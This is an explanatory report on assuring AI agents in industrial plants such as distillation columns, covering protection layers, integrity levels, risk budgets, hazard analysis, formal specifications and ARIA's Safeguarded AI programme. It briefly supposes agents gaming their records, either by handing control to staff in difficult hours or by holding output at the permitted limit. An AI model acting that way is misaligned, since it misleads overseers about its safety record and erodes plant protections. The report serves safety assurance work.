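# Assuring that autonomous AI agents in industrial operations do not cause harm

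## Industrial agents and the protections that plants already have

Refineries, chemical works, power grids and water utilities have run under automatic control for decades. Suppliers now offer them AI agents, which are systems that read plant data, choose an action, and either carry it out or propose it to a person. An agent might diagnose a failing pump, change a target temperature, or take full control of a piece of equipment. Before granting an agent any such authority, the operator (the organisation that runs the plant and is responsible for it) needs evidence that the plant will be no worse off than it is today. The damage a bad action can do depends heavily on the protections the plant already has to keep control errors from injuring people.

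### From the sensor to the valve

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through the column, and a condenser at the top removes the heat. When heat enters faster than the condenser can remove it, pressure builds. Columns hold a great deal of energy, and the paper *Instrumented Protective Systems for Distillation Operations* warns that failures within the system can overpressure the vessel, with potentially catastrophic results.

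A plant's control system consists of the conventional computers and controllers that run the process from minute to minute. If its setpoint (target value) for steam flow is 10 tonnes an hour and the flow meter on the steam line reads 9.5, it opens the steam valve slightly, takes a new reading a moment later and corrects again. Engineers call this circuit of sensor, controller and valve a control loop. Many columns have another loop above this one, which measures a temperature inside the column and raises or lowers the steam setpoint to hold that temperature. An agent would usually work at this upper level, choosing the steam setpoint while the existing loop moves the valve.

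If the loop fails and the valve stays wide open, pressure rises and an alarm sounds in the control room, where someone should cut the steam by hand. If nobody does, the safety instrumented system acts. This separate set of sensors, logic and shut-off valves brings the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. If that fails too, a relief valve opens under the pressure itself and vents the column. The remaining measures, such as fire protection and evacuation, only limit the damage. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, shows all these protections as rings around the process. A newer edition has replaced the first, IEC (2003).

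Layers of protection are useful only if they fail separately. The IEC standard therefore requires an ordinary control system to be separate enough from the safety system that it cannot compromise it, unless the control system itself meets the safety standard. If both systems rely on the same steam valve, for example, a valve that sticks open causes overpressure and also prevents the safety system from ending it. The standard forbids such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Once the safety system has tripped, it must normally hold the process in the safe state until someone resets it.

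An agent should therefore have at most write access to the control system, and no write access to the safety system. This may be hard to arrange. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cyber-security agency CISA issued with agencies from six other countries, lists bypasses of safety processes among the significant risks of putting AI into plant systems.

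Alarms are a weaker protection than valves because they depend on an operator having time to pay attention to them. *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that the control system at Romania's largest refinery used to generate more than 2 million alarms a month in normal operation, or about 46 a minute across the site. Emerson, which supplied the software, says a clean-up brought that below 50,000 a month. The industry guideline is no more than one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, which leaves little room for extra alarms caused by an agent's mistakes.

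### Two families of agent

Some agents are trained by reinforcement learning. During training, usually in a simulator, the software tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and shifts towards actions that score well. For the column, the score might reward product purity and penalise steam use. The result is a mathematical function that converts the current readings into a number, such as a new steam flow, each time the control system calls it. An engineer can list its narrow range of possible actions in advance.

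The other family of agents is built around a large language model, the kind of system that underlies chatbots. Xia's Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes how they work. Software turns the task and the current state of the plant into text and adds it to a fixed set of instructions. The model produces more text, which further software converts into a structured command that other machines can execute. Such an agent can read a maintenance log, call up a simulation, and write a work order in one session. It can also produce outputs that nobody listed in advance. *Industrial Agentic AI*, a review by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds that the models are probabilistic and their outputs can vary in ways that make decisions unreliable.

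The steam loop already runs all night with nobody touching it, so acting without people is not what makes agents new. Xia distinguishes automatic from autonomous systems by their environment. A traditional automatic system follows predefined rules under fully predictable conditions, while an autonomous one has to reason its way to an objective under conditions that are partly open. An agent's choice of action therefore comes from training, not from a rule that an engineer wrote down, and this causes most of the difficulty in assuring agents.

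### Four levels of authority

What an agent can do and what the operator lets it do are separate matters. For the column, permission comes in four levels:

1. Advise. The agent displays a recommended steam setpoint. Control-room staff enter it themselves or ignore it.
2. Act after approval. The agent prepares the change, and software sends it to the plant once a person accepts.
3. Write setpoints within limits. The agent changes the steam setpoint with no approval, but only inside a fixed range, say 8 to 11 tonnes an hour. The control system refuses anything else.
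4. Control continuously. The agent does the work of the control loop, issuing a fresh command every few seconds or minutes, and nobody reviews the individual moves.

From the third level on, a person no longer takes part in individual decisions, so only the limits and the plant's protections can stop a bad command.

Suppliers and researchers use other scales, and the same level number can mean different things on each. Ren and colleagues define five levels, from assistance with tools to agents that improve themselves. These levels grade what an agent can accomplish, not what it is allowed to do, so a very capable agent may still have permission only to advise. At the third level, people generally keep the right to confirm safety-critical operations. At the fourth, where agents coordinate several processes at once, people still supervise high-risk operations. At every level in their architecture,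 commands that affect physical equipment remain subject to that equipment's control logic and interlocks.

### How plants already reason about harm

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Process engineers break that risk into the severity and frequency of the harmful event, and they tolerate severe events only at very low frequencies. To estimate the frequency, they start with what triggers the event and then assess how likely each protection is to fail when needed, which is called its probability of failure on demand. A relief valve with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 fails, on average, once in every hundred times it is needed.

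The equipment maker ABB (2003) published a worked example in which the steam control loop of a distillation column fails, causing the column to rupture and a fire to follow.

| Step | Value | Running frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam control loop fails | 0.1 per year | 0.1 |
| Process design does not contain it | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Alarms and the response to them fail | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Additional mitigation, such as restricted access, fails | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
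| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Safety function fails | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

The last line is useful for comparing one arrangement of the plant with another, but it is not a forecast that the column will burn once in a hundred million years. The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently, and each value is a round number. The relief valve's 0.01 follows from ABB's product, and a handbook on this method from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers uses the same value for screening.

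In ABB's example, when the trigger is a loss of cooling water, the control system counts as an extra layer of protection and reduces the estimated risk by another factor of ten, since it may detect the rising pressure and cut the steam. When the trigger is the steam loop itself, the control system gets no credit because it cannot protect against its own failure. The same applies to an agent that sets the steam flow, so for this hazard it belongs in the top row of the table, among the causes, however reliable it usually is.

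Protections are also graded by how rarely they may fail. The grade is called a safety integrity level, or SIL, and runs from 1 to 4. The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the bands for each level from IEC 61508, the general standard for such safety functions. There are two scales because a trip that sits idle for years is rated by its chance of failing when called on, while a function that works continuously is rated by its dangerous failures per hour. The last column below converts the hourly rate into years.

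| SIL | Called on rarely: average probability of failure on demand | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Continuous use: average years between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |

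SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC tells designers to avoid needing it where they reasonably can.

An agent that trims steam is not a safety function and has no SIL, but the SIL bands give a sense of scale. ABB's steam loop, at one failure in ten years, falls just outside the weakest band. This fits the IEC rule that an ordinary control system may be credited with less than a tenfold reduction in risk, and that anyone claiming more must design it to the safety standard. There is no obvious basis for claiming a better figure for an agent that runs on the ordinary control system.

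The arithmetic also tells an operator what a worse agent would cost. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation for functions called on rarely:

required probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency of the harm ÷ frequency of demands

In ABB's example, the other layers reduce the frequency to 10⁻⁶ a year, so a target of 10⁻⁸ requires a safety function that fails no more than once in a hundred demands. If an agent made dangerous steam-loop failures ten times as frequent, the safety function would have to fail no more than once in a thousand demands to meet the same target. That is one SIL higher and probably requires new hardware. This calculation holds only if the agent doesn't affect the other layers. If the same agent also sorted the alarms, and the same fault made it hide the critical one, the alarm layer would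 fail too and the frequency would rise by up to another factor of ten.

These numbers are less useful for systematic failures. Engineers can measure how quickly valves wear out by tracking thousands of them, but a design error causes a failure every time the right conditions occur, and IEC concedes that many systematic causes of this kind can only be judged qualitatively. An agent's mistakes are largely systematic. If training left it with the wrong response to a drifting temperature sensor, it will set the same wrong steam flow on every column where it runs and the sensor drifts that way.

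### Capability and assurance

Capability is how well an agent performs its tasks, such as how often it finds a fault or how much steam it saves. Assurance is justified belief that a harmful behaviour is absent, or rare enough for the intended use. A year without accidents does not by itself justify that belief, because it may be due more to luck or the relief valve than to the agent.

In an invented example, an agent chooses the column's steam setpoint every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year, and 99.9% of its decisions are good. That is an excellent capability score, but it leaves about 35 bad decisions a year. If one bad decision in a hundred is bad enough to start the chain of events in ABB's table, the agent adds 0.35 such events a year to the 0.1 that the loop already causes, so the plant's protections face four and a half times as many demands as before. To hold the agent's share to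 0.01 a year, a tenth of the loop's, no more than one decision in 3.5 million could be that bad. An honest trial of 1,000 decisions would be nearly useless for checking this, because the supplier would expect to find only one error, most likely a harmless one.

Conversely, an agent that makes no change to the steam whenever its inputs look odd may save very little and score badly, yet be quite safe to connect.

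Bloomfield and Rushby say that to justify trust in a conventional system, engineers need a near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are, and why the design removes them. The engineers then set out this understanding and the evidence for it in a structured argument called an assurance case. Nobody has that understanding of a machine learning system, because training adjusts millions or billions of internal values by experiment, and nobody can explain why the result behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of responses, from collecting evidence about the AI itself to trusting it as little as possible and putting simpler, well-understood equipment around it. A plant with a working safety system already partly takes the latter approach, but that safety system was designed for the demands of the old controls, not those of an agent.

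### What agents may do in 2026

Most current systems advise staff rather than act themselves. In November 2026 the chemical company Evonik Oxeno announced that AI-based models were in live use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, including in a distillation process that separates 1-butene. The models recommend operating conditions, which people review before adjusting anything. Automatic transfer of the results to the control system is still in development. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after a dashboard was introduced, with the product still within specification. This before-and-after comparison measures efficiency, not how often the column comes near its pressure limit. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a trial at a Texas refinery in which a Honeywell assistant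 forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms, and left the response to staff.

Products built on language models mostly have less direct control over equipment. In December, Emerson released agents that help engineers with process simulations and planners with refinery schedules, under a user's direction (Emerson, 2026). The trade publication TechTarget finds that industrial agents today coordinate work (which technician, which part, which record to check) far more than they control machines. Ren and colleagues likewise judge the field to be at an early stage, often reliant on predefined workflows and still limited in process control. Some planned agents have less clearly defined authority. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, the three companies plan agents that will "recommend or initiate" corrective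 actions while personnel keep critical decisions. "Recommend" is the lowest of the four levels of authority, but "initiate" could be any of the other three, so an operator would need to know which actions the agents can only recommend and which they can initiate.

Some AI agents do control industrial processes continuously, and these use reinforcement learning. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, such agents run part of the process through the existing control system and leave the safety and interlock functions intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*.

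The reasons the rest lag behind are less well documented for plants than for software. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents that help write software, and places their accounts on a six-level maturity scale. Everything in production use fell in the lowest three levels, although people at four of the companies described experiments that went beyond what they had in production. The paper attributes the shortfall to a gap in verification, including the lack of any way to qualify an agent for the work. Bad code can usually be rolled back before it hurts anyone, but overpressuring a column cannot be undone that way.

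## Turning "must not make things worse" into a specification

If an operator tells a supplier only that "the agent must not make things worse", the requirement is too vague to test. It could mean that no single action does harm, that average results do not fall, or that severe events do not become more frequent. An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The operator therefore has to decide which it intends, choose what to compare the agent with, and quantify both.

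### Three meanings of "worse"

A rule that judges each action separately can forbid normal operation and still miss real dangers, although it sounds the strictest. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a start-up's report on AI for pharmaceutical logistics, contains such a rule: a system that reroutes refrigerated medicines must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a shipment leaving its temperature range. At the distillation column, a rule like this would forbid every increase in steam, because each one brings the pressure slightly nearer its limit, yet the present controls make small increases all day. Judging actions separately also misses their combined effect. If the agent may add 0.3 tonnes an hour every 15 minutes, and each addition is harmless by itself, ten in a row still take the steam from 8 tonnes an hour to 11. The rule would also overlook an agent that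 does nothing while the cooling water fails.

Average results, such as the 6% steam saving that Evonik Oxeno reported, are easier to measure, but they can improve while the plant becomes more dangerous. Suppose an agent cuts a column's £2 million annual steam bill by 5%, saving £100,000 a year. Pressure rises that only the protections can stop happen 0.1 times a year under the present controls and 0.5 times a year under the agent. Each rise trips the column and costs £20,000 in lost production, so the extra trips cost £8,000 a year. If the two remaining protections each fail once in a hundred demands, the chance of a rupture goes from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000. Even if a rupture costs £100 million, this increase adds only £4,000 to the expected annual cost.

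The operator is £88,000 a year better off on average, even after subtracting the expected cost of a rupture, but a rupture is five times as likely. In about six years out of ten there would be no dangerous pressure rise, and the plant manager would see only the saving.

Averages of process readings have the same weakness. An agent can lower a column's average pressure and still trip it far more often. Suppose the column trips at 2.0 bar. The present controls hold an average of 1.5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, while the agent holds an average of 1.4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. If the readings are normally distributed, about one in 3.5 million exceeds 2.0 bar under the present controls, compared with about one in 740 under the agent.

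HASH rejects the average as a standard for medicines and asks for systems that are "safe by design, not just safe on average". The operator of a pressure vessel needs all three meanings of "must not make things worse", each for a different purpose. Averages can be the standard for steam use and product quality. Rules on single actions become hard limits, as long as they also cover sequences of actions and failures to act. For ruptures, the specification needs to set a maximum frequency.

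### Worse than what?

The natural comparison is with the baseline, meaning the plant as it runs today with its present controls and staff. Two other comparisons are also in use. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has used more than one in its AI safety programme. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked for systems that improve on existing operations. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

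The choice of baseline can change whether an agent counts as making things worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 cooling-water failures, a column reaches its trip pressure 90 times if nobody intervenes, 10 times under the present controls and staff, 3 times at the company's best-run site, and 30 times under the agent. The agent prevents two thirds of the trips that would happen with no intervention, but it allows three times as many as the present controls and staff do.

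Doing nothing is still a useful comparison for deciding whether an agent caused an event, because some columns would have tripped whatever the agent did. It may also be the only comparison available for a task that nobody performs today. But it needs a definition, because doing nothing with the steam could mean holding the last setpoint or shutting the valve, which lead to very different outcomes during a cooling failure.

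Comparison with best available practice matters where the present plant performs poorly. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects a major-hazard site to demonstrate that it has identified all its major accident hazards and taken all necessary measures to prevent such accidents and limit their consequences. HSE also applies the ALARP principle, that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. An operator whose column trips twice as often as similar columns elsewhere would have trouble defending an agent by showing that the column trips no more often than before.

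Whatever the agent is compared with, the specification has to state who is responsible for an event after a handover. Otherwise, an agent that hands the column back to control-room staff whenever conditions become difficult will have a clean record, because the staff will be in charge during the worst hours. One remedy is to count any excursion within, say, 30 minutes after a handover against the agent.

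No trial can prove that two event rates are exactly equal. The operator therefore fixes a non-inferiority margin before the test, which is the largest worsening it would still accept. The term comes from drug trials, where a new treatment with other advantages may be allowed to perform slightly worse than the old one. In symbols, the supplier has to show that

agent's event rate − baseline event rate < margin

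with high confidence, which for rare events takes far more operating time than most trials provide. A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown this, because a short trial would rarely find a difference even if the agent were much worse.

The baseline also has to stay fixed when the supplier updates the agent. If each new version is allowed to be 10% worse than the one before, five updates can raise the rate to 61% above the original without any update exceeding the margin.

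### From hazards to limits

Process engineers usually begin with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the plant drawings one section at a time and combines words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each combination, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it. "More flow" in the column's steam line might come from a stuck valve or a flow meter that reads low. The result is overpressure, which the alarm, the interlock (the part of the safety system that shuts off the steam) and the relief valve protect against. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* lists HAZOP results among the evidence that can support an operator's claims about a major-hazard site.

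With an agent in place, the team adds another possible cause to that row, which is that the agent requests too much steam. HAZOP is less helpful for working out why the agent would do so, or when a normally sensible request becomes dangerous. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from control theory, starts from those questions. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. This suits trained agents because they can cause an accident even when no component has failed.

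The analysis starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the column, the loss is death or injury from a rupture, and the hazard is pressure above the vessel's limit. The next step is to diagram who controls what. The agent sends setpoints down to the control system, which moves the valve, and temperature and pressure readings travel back up. Control-room staff sit above the agent and can override it.

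The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) follows the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), which distinguishes four types of unsafe control action. The table applies these types to the steam setpoint.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example at the column | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | Cooling weakens and the agent leaves the steam where it is | Cut the steam when pressure passes 1.8 bar |
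| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The agent adds steam when the condenser is already at capacity | Never ask for more steam than the condenser can handle |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent cuts the steam ten minutes after the pressure starts to climb | Make the cut within two minutes |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent restores the steam while the pressure is still high | Hold the cut until pressure falls below 1.6 bar |

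A rule that inspects only the commands an agent sends would cover the second row and miss most of the others.

The analysts then look for causes, which the handbook sorts into two groups. In the first, the controller issues the unsafe command, for example because a drifting temperature sensor makes the column appear too cold. In the second, the command is sound but the plant does not carry it out properly. For example, the agent calls for less steam, but the valve sticks or somebody has left the loop in manual mode. Further training can't prevent a stuck valve, so the agent's specification has to be accompanied by requirements for the equipment around it. The last step turns each finding into a safety requirement.

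This work is slow, and an operator may want a language model to do it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that analysts apply STPA to aircraft, infusion pumps and braking controllers but never to the AI tool that helps them, although that tool is also relevant to safety. The paper applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the software checks around it and the on-call engineer as controllers. It derives 29 principles for the tool, each tied to a point in the code that enforces it. If the tool overlooks the column's stuck valve, the specification will omit it, and an agent can pass every test without handling it.

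Several of the constraints need numbers. Engineers can take many of these, section by section, from the design of the equipment. The column's agent may set a rate between 8 and 11 tonnes an hour and raise it by no more than 0.3 tonnes an hour in any 15 minutes. HASH lists similar limits for pharmaceutical manufacturing, including limits on heating rate as well as temperature, because a fast change between two acceptable temperatures can still do damage.

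A fixed range may not be enough. Suppose the condenser can handle the vapour from 12 tonnes of steam an hour when the cooling water is at 20 °C, but only 10.5 when it is at 28 °C. The upper limit of 11 tonnes is then too high on a hot afternoon. The limit has to change with the condenser's capacity, which the control system can only estimate.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) uses an office building as a worked example of handling uncertain estimates. The tenants' agreement sets a summer range of 21 to 26 °C, which an agent acting for them may relax by up to one degree in return for payment. When the building receives a request from the electricity grid to reduce demand, the building's agent proposes to let the rooms warm up. A verifier tests the proposal against the worst case within the stated margin of error, not the central forecast.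 The building's agent then has to revise its plan, so it cools the rooms beforehand and offers a reduction of 120 kilowatts instead of 150. The carbon forecast is too uncertain to check each event in advance, so emissions are accounted for in a later audit.

That example is only theoretical, but the same rule works for the column. If the estimated condenser capacity is 11.2 tonnes an hour, give or take 0.4, the agent may use at most 10.8. An audit afterwards would be acceptable for steam consumption, but it would come too late to prevent overpressure.

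### From limits to a formula

English leaves gaps that a test engineer has to fill by guessing. "Cut the steam if pressure is high" does not state how soon, how far or for how long. Temporal logic closes these gaps by adding time to ordinary logical statements. G means "at every moment", F≤2 means "at some moment within the next two minutes", and W means "stays true unless and until". Let s be the steam setpoint in tonnes an hour, s₁₅ its value 15 minutes earlier, c the pessimistic estimate of what the condenser can handle, and p the pressure in bar. The column's requirements become:

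G (8 ≤ s ≤ 11 and s ≤ c)

G (s − s₁₅ ≤ 0.3)

G (p > 1.8 → F≤2 ((s = 8) W (p < 1.6)))

The third line requires that whenever pressure exceeds 1.8 bar, the setpoint goes to 8 within two minutes and stays there until pressure drops below 1.6 bar. It covers commands that are missing, late or stopped too soon. A computer can check recorded or simulated data against all three lines, and an engineer can sometimes prove that they hold for a mathematical model of the plant.

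Writing the formulas also exposes conflicts. Limiting changes to 0.3 in both directions would forbid the emergency cut from 10 to 8, so the second line restricts only increases. If the condenser's capacity falls below 8, no setpoint satisfies the first line, and the agent needs a rule for giving up control. An agent that acts every 15 minutes cannot meet the two-minute deadline, so either it must run more often or the ordinary control system must make the emergency cut.

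Real equipment fails at random, so no controller can absolutely guarantee that a requirement will hold at every moment. Ammann therefore describes specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims. In a post for the research lab Ink & Switch, Dei Vilkinsons, the chief executive of HASH, separates what a system should optimise from what must never happen, and notes that the "never" is certified up to a small probability, ε. In the post's example of a delayed vaccine shipment, the system may trade off waste, delay and cost, but it must never deliver a batch that has failed a quality check or still needs one.

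A value of ε means little without a time period. If an agent sets the steam every 15 minutes and one decision in a million is dangerous, a dangerous event occurs about once every 29 years. Whether this is acceptable depends on the plant's other protections.

### The column's frequency budget

Suppose the operator will tolerate a rupture once in 100,000 years. Two protections stand between a dangerous pressure rise and a rupture, the interlock and the relief valve, and each fails once in 100 demands. The example gives no credit to the alarm. If the protections fail independently, the operator can work backwards:

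permitted dangerous rises = tolerable ruptures ÷ (interlock failure × relief valve failure)

= 0.00001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.1 a year

All causes together may therefore start at most one such rise in ten years. The ordinary control system uses up most of that allowance. Slides by HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's HSE, confirm that when an ordinary control system is the initiating cause, IEC 61511 does not let an operator claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or 0.088 a year. The safety consultancy Kenexis traces the limit to clause 8.2.2, which it calls probably the most disputed sentence in the standard, because claiming a lower failure rate turns an ordinary control loop into SIL 1 safety equipment.

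The remainder is about 0.012 dangerous pressure rises a year. The agent is therefore allowed to cause at most one in about 80 years, or one in about 2.8 million decisions.

This allowance is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Arrangement | Permitted rises a year, all causes | Left for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Control system's failures rounded up to 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0 |
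| Interlock runs inside the ordinary control system and fails once in 10 demands | 0.01 | None: the control system alone exceeds the budget almost ninefold |
| Separate interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands | 1.0 | 0.91 |

ABB's worked example used the rounded figure of 0.1, so an agent may have no allowance if the operator follows ordinary practice. The third row shows what an operator loses by giving up a separate interlock. Kenexis notes that a standby controller does not count as redundancy.

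The better interlock in the last row would not solve the problem. It leaves room for almost one dangerous rise a year, but each rise would trip the column, leaving the plant worse off than before. That rate is also near the limit for using simple multiplication, because HSE treats a protection as rarely used only if the plant needs it no more than once a year. Above that, the hourly scale applies instead.

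The example has ignored loss of cooling water, a blocked vapour line and mistakes during start-up, which can also overpressure the column. Chambers compares two ways to do this kind of calculation, called layer-of-protection analysis: assessing one initiating event at a time, or assessing all the events that lead to the same accident together. The choice could decide whether an agent passes. If the control system and the agent each cause 0.088 dangerous pressure rises a year, each by itself leads to 0.88 ruptures in 100,000 years and meets the target, but together they lead to 1.75 and miss it. Only the combined calculation measures the full risk to people standing next to the column, who are exposed to both causes.

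The agent's 0.012 is also a problem because it converts to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate is in the SIL 1 band, so it is lower than a supplier may claim for an agent on ordinary control equipment.

The operator could instead treat the agent as part of the control system, which HSL's slides define as everything needed for basic process control, including the actions of staff. An agent that takes over setpoint changes from staff would then replace one source of error with another, and a single figure of 0.088 would cover the whole system. This is reasonable if the agent replaces an existing source of error, but the operator would still need evidence that the system achieves 0.088 with the agent in place.

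The budget is also an absolute limit, whereas "must not make things worse" is relative. With the control system alone, the column ruptures 0.88 times in 100,000 years. An agent that uses its full allowance raises this to 1.0, which still meets the operator's target but is 14% more risk. The operator would have accepted a non-inferiority margin of that size, perhaps without noticing. An operator that wants no worsening at all has to reduce the risk from another cause by as much as the agent adds.

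### ARIA's attempt to collect requirements

Much of the information in the column example is available only to operators: which hazards matter, how the plant performs today, and how much risk is tolerable. ARIA tried to get this information from them through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The original plan combined a mathematical model of the application, a safety specification, and a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI agents against both. ARIA opened the applications part early, in August 2024, so that operators' needs would shape the tools.

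The call offered £5.4 million to about ten teams. Some would develop products, and others would be customers who supplied information on "the baseline of current operations" and helped design the tests. Teams were to draft models and specifications by hand, starting with simple problems and moving to harder ones. ARIA then planned to put a little over £8 million into two to four full-time teams, hoping that an operator would be using such a system in practice by 2028.

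Suitable applications had to meet seven criteria. The problem should come in graded sizes, rest on settled science and not be so sensitive to its starting conditions that prediction fails. The unreliability of AI should be the barrier to its adoption. The data should be free of bias, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it. The potential value should run to billions of pounds, and there should be an existing predictor or controller to compare the new one with. ARIA's list of candidates included chemical process operations and water systems.

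A distillation column fits most of these criteria well, since its physics is familiar and its steam loop provides a baseline. But the criteria also select the cases in which a specification is easiest to write, so success with them would be little evidence about a process that its own engineers do not fully understand. ARIA nevertheless set a higher standard than non-inferiority. It wanted both better performance and better robustness than existing operations, so an agent that saved steam but tripped the column as often as before would fall short.

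One of the funded projects, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and concerned the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its electricity grid over the next decade. According to the project, central control of so many devices is infeasible because it would need too much computation and communication. Many cooperating agents trained by reinforcement learning could do the job, but grid companies have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The researchers set out to build test problems of increasing size, a software platform for training and comparing agents, and a list of requirements for the gatekeeper. Their stated aim was to give grid operators the confidence to adopt such agents.

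Choosing a baseline is harder in the grid case. If nobody can control all these devices centrally today, the agent has no direct equivalent to be compared with. The closest comparisons are a smaller or costlier scheme, or a grid on which owners charge their cars whenever they like. The second option amounts to doing nothing, and an agent could beat it while still being less reliable than a grid company would accept.

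SAILS, a HASH-led project on pharmaceutical supply chains, was the most extensive effort to question practitioners. In 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. They described decisions that depend on experience and informal negotiation. Much of the logic, including when someone may bend a rule, exists only in experts' heads. Planners also correct their software's output by hand when they know it is wrong, for instance when the pandemic years distort a forecast.

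HASH turned what it learned into safety criteria for six uses of AI. Many are absolute statements in plain English, such as the rule that a system must always correctly detect a temperature excursion and respond to it. None states how often the system may fail. For planning factory capacity five to ten years ahead, HASH concedes that the system can offer only probability estimates. The criteria are therefore about as developed as the column's STPA table, which comes before any formula or frequency budget. The last of HASH's six steps towards deployment is letting an AI system act automatically, and its conditions for that step include formal safety requirements and risk tolerances.

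HASH sells the kind of software its report recommends, which is a reason for caution about the report's optimism. Its account of the obstacles is more persuasive because it goes against the company's interest. Getting usable data was the most consistent barrier, particularly from factory equipment that stores its records locally. The team prioritized supply-chain pilots, where the decision logic is clearer and less depends on hardware, and so moved away from the kind of equipment that the column represents.

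ARIA then changed direction, and in November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He also wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology.

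ARIA dropped the second round of funding for physical applications in 2026. A notice on its *Safeguarded AI* page gives two main reasons. First, the programme had hoped to show that releasing powerful models under a gatekeeper was safer than offering them as a general chat service. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which rapid progress had disproved. Second, ARIA judged that it could achieve more by broadening its mathematical tools and demonstrating them in cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. The existing projects would run to their planned end, and a few might receive extensions. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

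None of these reasons is a finding that specifications for physical plants do not work, but the decision means that the funding round meant to take such systems from paper to a deployable product never took place. The call now open under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for security-critical software. Ammann still hopes to reach industrial processes as the tools mature, and leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that HASH is continuing pilots in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains and manufacturing, and is looking for more industrial partners.

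### What the numbers leave out, and who sets them

A specification covers only the hazards its writers thought of and the quantities the plant measures. In the column's formulas, p is the pressure sensor's reading. If the sensor reads 0.3 bar low, the agent can satisfy every formula while the true pressure exceeds 2.0 bar. The formulas also omit slow damage. An agent that moves the valve much more often than the old controller did may wear it out while staying within the permitted limits, and the interlock may rely on that same valve.

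Limits can also change how the column is run. Under the present controls it might spend an hour a year at 11 tonnes of steam. An agent that earns a higher score for more output has a reason to stay at 11 whenever the formulas allow it. The level that engineers chose as a rare extreme would then become the normal operating point, and the failure rates they assumed for the protections might no longer hold. Limiting the time spent near the boundary would help, but only if someone foresees the problem.

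Better verification makes these omissions more important. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those most carefully. Auditors need some informal knowledge of the kind HASH found in its interviews. An experienced control-room worker may know things that no drawing shows, such as that the column behaves oddly after heavy rain.

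The operator initially chooses the tolerable frequency and also receives the savings. An engineer can derive 0.1 dangerous rises a year from one rupture in 100,000 years, but has no formula for choosing the 100,000. In the cheaper-steam example, the company gains £88,000 a year, while its employees and neighbours face a fivefold increase in the chance of a rupture.

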